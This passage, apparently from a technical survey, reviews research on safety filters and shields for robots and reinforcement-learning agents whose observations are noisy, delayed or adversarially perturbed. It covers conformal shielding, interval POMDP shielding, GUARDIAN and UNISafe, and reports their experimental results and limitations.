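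Fan and colleagues also attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. They used a budget of 0.10, two to four times the budget in the original experiments.

| Defense | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Reward-raising training | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Cost-raising training | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, action difference | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
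| Smoothness penalty, cost-raising | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Here the smoothness penalty did better than adversarial training, the reverse of the original ranking. In Drone-Run, adversarially trained policies had a higher cost than the undefended policy. The larger budget may explain some of this, because the policies had never trained with errors of that size. The attack was also different, and each entry comes from only one trained policy. The smoothness penalty also reduced return in Drone-Run from 1,137 to 553. Neither defense is reliable enough to use without testing it at the error sizes expected in use.

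Driving more slowly also helped. In Car-Run, the slower FOCOPS policies, with returns of 721 to 794 compared with 853 for PPO-Lagrangian, had zero cost at perturbation budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for PPO-Lagrangian. The FOCOPS policies had no special defense, so a fair test of adversarial training should include an ordinary policy that drives as slowly as the adversarially trained one.

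In a physical trial, a small camera-guided robot drove around an indoor track. Fan and colleagues assumed the attacker had compromised the image-processing software, and they didn't try to fool the camera itself. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack. It stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random errors of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without errors.

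## Perturbed observations: shields and safety filters

When a constrained policy acts on a false reading, no later check can catch the mistake. Adding a shield often fails to catch it too, because most of the shields described so far treat readings as exact. Newer designs compute which true states could have produced a reading and look for an action that is safe in all of them. Sometimes no such action exists, so these designs often reduce accidents but leave the agent stuck in more runs.

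### Humanoid filters with noisy or delayed distances

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, tested filters that take their readings as exact. SPARK is a benchmark for safety filters on humanoid robots. In the one task they chose, a simulated Unitree G1 had to reach a goal with its arms without touching stationary obstacles. The filters were classical ones, which use fixed formulas instead of trained networks:

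- PFM (potential field method) pushes the robot away from obstacles.
- SMA (sliding mode) reacts when the robot reaches the boundary of a constraint.
- CBF (control barrier function) limits how quickly the robot may approach danger.
- SSA (safe set algorithm) and the related SSS choose actions that keep the robot in a set of safe states.

Ghosh and colleagues altered the distances between the robot and obstacles just before the filter used them, without changing the physics. In some runs they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10. In others they gave the filter distances that were up to 10 steps old. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they counted the steps in which the robot was colliding with an obstacle.

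A filter's resistance to noise doesn't predict its resistance to delay. PFM had many more collisions even at low and medium noise, while CBF and SSS changed little. With the longest delay, PFM had the fewest collisions and SSA the most. The size of these effects is uncertain because the results were published as plots without numerical values. The obstacles also stood still, so a delayed reading missed only the robot's own movement. Delayed readings of a walking person would probably be more dangerous.

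A third test left the distances correct and added obstacles. The table shows the number of steps in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| PFM | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| SMA | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| SSS | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| SSA | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four filters tied for safest with 5 obstacles. CBF was safest with 15 obstacles, and SMA was safest with 30. A designer who tested only with 5 obstacles would have had no reason to prefer CBF to PFM, but PFM had six times as many collision steps as CBF with 30.

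The exact ranking is unreliable. Three of the five filters had fewer collisions with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that chance or the placement of the obstacles mattered as well as their number. Full runs often took several hours, so Ghosh and colleagues could use only a few random seeds. Some filters repeatedly reported that no action satisfied all the constraints, but the researchers did not count how often, so some collisions may have happened because the filter had no solution and others because it chose a bad one. The results also provide little evidence about learned safety policies, which may react to noise quite differently from a fixed formula.

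### Missing information is not wrong information

A sensor can leave things out without being wrong. A robot that sees only two cells in each direction lacks information about the rest of the room, but what it sees is true. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield for such robots. It keeps a set $B$ of all the states the robot could be in. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new set is

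$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } o \text{ is possible in } s' \,\}.$$

The shield permits an action only if the robot can still stay safe starting from every set that might result. This calculation needs a list of possible transitions and observations, but not their probabilities.

In one of the test worlds, the agent had to reach a door while a faster robot moved around out of sight. At one point the shield blocked the agent from moving in two directions. The agent scanned the room instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

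Carr and colleagues trained agents in six such grid worlds for 5,000 episodes each. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 episodes per world contained a violation during learning, and 1,023 did afterwards. With the shield, there were none in either phase. Unshielded agents still made unsafe choices when given the set $B$ as an extra input. Fading the shield out gradually resulted in 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards, compared with 1,867 and 502 for switching it off suddenly.

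A shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the goal stay reachable, which keeps the agent out of dead ends. The agent may still take a long time to reach the goal. In the world with the door, a shielded agent moving at random reached it in only 8% of episodes.

This method can fail when a sensor makes an error that the model lists as impossible. Suppose the robot is in cell A and a faulty sensor returns a reading that the model rules out there. The update removes A from the set $B$, so the shield no longer checks whether actions are safe in the robot's actual position. The designer can prevent this by listing the misreading as possible. But a neural network that interprets camera images may occasionally confuse almost any two positions. If the model lists every such confusion, $B$ grows until few actions are safe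 in every position it contains, because the method treats a one-in-a-million misreading the same as a common one.

### Conformal shielding: safe in every predicted state

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, leave out the rarest confusions. They use conformal prediction, which also supplies the safety margin in Adaptive Shielding, to turn each camera image into a set $\bar S$ of likely states. On images like those used for calibration, the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If $\Delta(s)$ is the set of actions that an ordinary shield permits in state $s$, the conformal shield permits

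$$\hat\Delta(\bar S) = \bigcap_{s \in \bar S} \Delta(s).$$

In one example, an aircraft on a taxiway has three possible positions. It must steer right when it is near the left edge and left when it is near the right edge, and any action is safe in the center.

| Predicted set | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Center | Left, straight, right |
| Left edge, center | Right |
| Center, right edge | Left |
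| All three positions | None |

Suppose the aircraft is near the left edge, but the network gives the center a probability of 70%, the left edge 25% and the right edge 5%. A shield that uses only the most likely position permits steering left, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway. If calibration has set the cutoff at 20%, the predicted set contains the left edge and the center, and a shield that uses this set permits only steering right. A higher confidence level might lower the cutoff to 4%. The set would then contain all three positions, and the shield would permit no action.

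#### Local and global safety

An action is locally safe if some way of choosing the later actions keeps the probability of failure over the next few steps below a threshold $\lambda$. The definition assumes that the agent perceives its state perfectly from the next step on. Scarbro and colleagues aim for the permitted actions to be locally safe with the chosen confidence, but they leave the proof to future work. The proof is difficult because the shield changes which positions the aircraft visits, so its images no longer follow the distribution of the calibration images.

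Global safety concerns the whole run. Here Scarbro and colleagues proved a bound only for agents with perfect perception. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}) \le 1 - (1-\lambda)^n .$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, the bound is 96%, which guarantees very little even when every reading is correct. Perception errors also accumulate. If each predicted set independently has a 95% chance of containing the true state, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 sets do.

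#### The taxiing case study

Scarbro and colleagues used a simulated wheeled robot with a camera in place of the aircraft. They divided its safe range into five distances from the centerline and three headings, which gives 15 states. They collected 5,500 images from random positions, used 15% of them for calibration, and calculated the probability of each outcome over runs of up to 30 steps.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% lowered the probability of failure and raised the probability of getting stuck. A shield that used the network's single best estimate never got stuck, but it generally failed more often. The conformal shield completed more runs than this baseline at 95% confidence but fewer at the higher levels.

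Scarbro and Mangal (2026) later measured this trade-off in simulation in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, running the conformal shield with a trained controller for 20 steps per run. At 99.5% confidence, 12.5% of runs failed, 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished. At 95%, none got stuck but 75% failed. A taxiing aircraft that gets stuck can stop and call an operator, so 99.5% confidence may be acceptable there, even though the aircraft would rarely complete its task.

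The confidence level also depends on the weather in the calibration images. If fog makes the network misread more images than it did during calibration, the predicted sets contain the true state less often than the confidence level specifies. The shield cannot detect this from the sets alone.

### Interval POMDP shielding: uncertain error rates

The conformal shield starts afresh with each image. Scarbro and Mangal's own shield uses the history too. It tracks a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the standard update is

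$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'') \sum_s P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)},$$

where $Z(o \mid s)$ is the probability that the network reports $o$ when the true state is $s$. (A model with hidden states of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

Scarbro and Mangal estimate the rates $Z$ from labelled images and give each one a Clopper–Pearson interval, as Robust Shielding does for transition probabilities. Each history then leads to a range of beliefs. The shield permits an action only if, under every belief in that range, the probability that an ordinary shield would permit the action is at least $\beta$.

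Their worked example has two states, which could be the left edge and the center of the taxiway. The aircraft isn't moving, and the belief that it is near the left edge lies between 40% and 60%. The network now reports "left edge". It does so with a probability of 70% to 90% when the aircraft really is there, and 20% to 40% when it is in the center. The new belief is lowest if the old belief was 40% and the two reporting rates are 70% and 40%. It is highest if they are 60%, 90% and 20%. Multiplying each belief by its reporting rate gives

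$$b'_{\min} = \frac{0.28}{0.28 + 0.24} \approx 0.54, \qquad b'_{\max} = \frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.08} \approx 0.87 .$$

Suppose a hard right turn is safe only near the left edge, and $\beta$ is 0.6. A shield that uses the midpoint of every range calculates a belief of 0.73 and permits the turn. The interval shield blocks it because the belief could be as low as 0.54.

The exact range of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the interval shield calculates a slightly larger range that must contain it. Another version needs less computation because it follows 500 sampled beliefs instead, but it can miss the worst belief and has no guarantee.

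#### Fewer failures, more stuck runs

Scarbro and Mangal compared these shields on a taxiing task with 16 states and on a maze in which 50 states produce only three different observations. They ran 200 episodes for each shield at several thresholds, drawing error rates at random from the intervals. The table shows the threshold with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Taxiing: failed / stuck / finished | Maze: failed / stuck / finished |
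|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Set of possible states (Carr and colleagues) | 9% / 91% / 0% | 1% / 99% / 0% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% / 49% | 16% / 52.5% / 31.5% |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% / 47% | 8.5% / 86% / 5.5% |
| Interval shield | 25.5% / 21.5% / 53% | 5.5% / 80.5% / 14% |

On the taxiing task, Carr and colleagues' shield could not guarantee safety from any starting point, so it blocked almost every action. Shields that used probabilities made the task possible, but a quarter of the runs with the interval shield still failed.

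The single-belief shield looks better if the designer picks the threshold that completes the most runs. With that threshold, it finished 63% of runs on the taxiing task and failed in 36%, while the interval shield finished 53%. It took about 9 microseconds per decision, compared with 83 milliseconds for the interval shield. On a cart-pole task where each observation nearly identified the state, every shield that was fast enough to test finished at least 97% of runs. The interval shield was too slow for that task and for a larger one with 344 states.

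Scarbro and Mangal also compared the interval shield with the conformal one on the same simulated camera. The interval shield failed more often (32% compared with 12.5%), but it finished 22% of runs, while the conformal shield finished 2%. Because all the methods in these comparisons are shields, the results don't show how often the same controller would fail without one, or whether a constrained policy trained on perturbed observations would do better.

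#### What the intervals cover

Unlike the conformal shield, the interval shield has a global guarantee. In the tested models, with high probability over the labelled images, the agent stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $\beta^H$. This bound is 36% for $\beta = 0.95$ and 20 steps. In the taxiing simulations, 66% of runs at this threshold avoided failure.

The guarantee holds even if the agent visits different positions from those in the data, because each state has its own error rate. It fails if an error rate falls outside its interval. Fog could raise the rate of misreadings far above an interval estimated in clear weather. Collecting more clear-weather images would not help, just as collecting more samples from the dry bridge did not.

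Persistent errors are also a problem, because the update treats each new report as independent evidence about the state. If a dirty lens causes the same misreading ten times in a row, the belief in the wrong state can grow stronger each time. The shield also needs an exact model of the dynamics, so it doesn't cover the wet road and the faulty sensor together.

### GUARDIAN: every state behind a bounded error

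Probabilities are of little use against an attacker, who can choose a rare error at every step. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, assume only that the attacker changes each sensor value by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Their filter works in three steps:

1. It takes the received image and considers every image within $\varepsilon$ of it. One of these must be the true image.
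2. A neural network verification tool calculates the lowest and highest position that the robot's perception network could return for any of these images. The filter widens this range by the network's largest normal error, which gives a set $\bar X_t$ that contains the true state.
3. It checks the proposed action against every state in the set.

For the check, the filter uses a value function $V$ from the same kind of game as in ISAACS, which is negative where the worst disturbance could force a failure. The score of an action is

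$$\Phi(\bar X_t, a) = \min_{s \in \bar X_t,\; d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(s, a, d)\big).$$

The filter accepts the proposed action if its score is at least 0, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. It therefore always has an action to execute, even where a conformal shield would have none.

The proof guarantees that action's safety only if, near the boundary of the safe region, one direction of control improves safety in every at-risk state in the set. For example, steering right helps in all of those states if they are all near the left edge of a runway. If the set stretches from one edge to the other, steering right improves safety in some states but reduces it in others, so the guarantee no longer applies. The filter has to check this condition while it runs, because the size of the set depends on the image.

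#### Tests under attack

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 10 m of a runway's centerline. An attacker with full knowledge of the perception network altered the images with a budget of 0.021. The aircraft left the runway without a filter but stayed on it with GUARDIAN, although the set of possible states extended beyond the edge for about 3 m of the journey. Over that stretch, the filter commanded a full right turn, which was the safe direction for every state in the set. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds between actions.

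All 100,000 simulated trajectories that fitted the received images stayed on the runway. However, they all belong to one attacked journey, so they are a check on the calculation for that journey rather than 100,000 separate attacks.

In a second test, a simulated vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks and had to stay inside a square while an attacker shifted the measurements by up to 0.05. An ordinary filter, which used the same kind of value function but treated the measurements as exact, let some vehicles leave the square. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside in all 20 runs with each of two landmark layouts. When three of the landmarks lay roughly along a diagonal, small measurement errors caused larger position errors in some parts of the square, and GUARDIAN kept a greater distance from the boundary there. GUARDIAN recalculates its margin for sensor error at every step, whereas the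 braking example used the same extra metre everywhere.

Rober and colleagues compared GUARDIAN with three control barrier filters that allow for measurement error, on a system with a single state variable. Two of the filters were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third crossed the safety boundary. When the budget rose from 0.1 to 0.2, one of the cautious filters could no longer find a permitted action. Rober and colleagues don't report how often GUARDIAN overrode the controller, so its effect on normal driving is unknown.

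The budget is the assumption most likely to fail. If the real error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the true state may lie outside the set, and the filter may push the aircraft in the wrong direction. Fog can cause the same failure without an attacker, by raising the network's normal error above the value its designers measured. A large budget protects against both, but it widens the set until the proof's condition no longer holds. The method also depends on a value function calculated on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than a few state variables; the aircraft had three and the vehicle had four.

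### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

A robot arm that works from camera images has too many possible states to put in a grid. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A safety policy can then learn entirely from these predictions.

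Such predictions can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. In one example, a model's training data never showed a car entering a certain dangerous area. When the model predicted the result of driving in, its predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on this model would have allowed the car to enter.

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement $u$. The safety margin becomes

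$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\big\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u) \,\big\},$$

where $\ell(z)$ is negative in a known failure and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore also negative whenever the disagreement exceeds $u_{\max}$. The safety policy trains on this margin, so it learns to steer back towards familiar situations before the robot reaches an unfamiliar one. Conformal prediction sets $u_{\max}$ so that the filter rarely flags familiar movements by mistake.

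In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran the same task policy from 1,000 starting positions with different filters.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
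| UNISafe, with randomness counted as uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and slightly raised the success rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. The last version, which also reacted to ordinary randomness in the blocks' movement, had slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of its runs ended without a result. On a physical arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. Fewer of them toppled it with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures.

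These tests changed the situations the robot got into but not the accuracy of its cameras. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. Their calibration limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar data.

A false reading can closely resemble the training images. If a camera has slipped and shows the block 2 cm to the left of its true position, the networks may agree closely on what will happen next, but their prediction will be wrong for the real block because it starts from the wrong position. A badly blurred image is more likely to increase the disagreement and trigger the safety policy, but that policy has to choose its action from the same blurred image.
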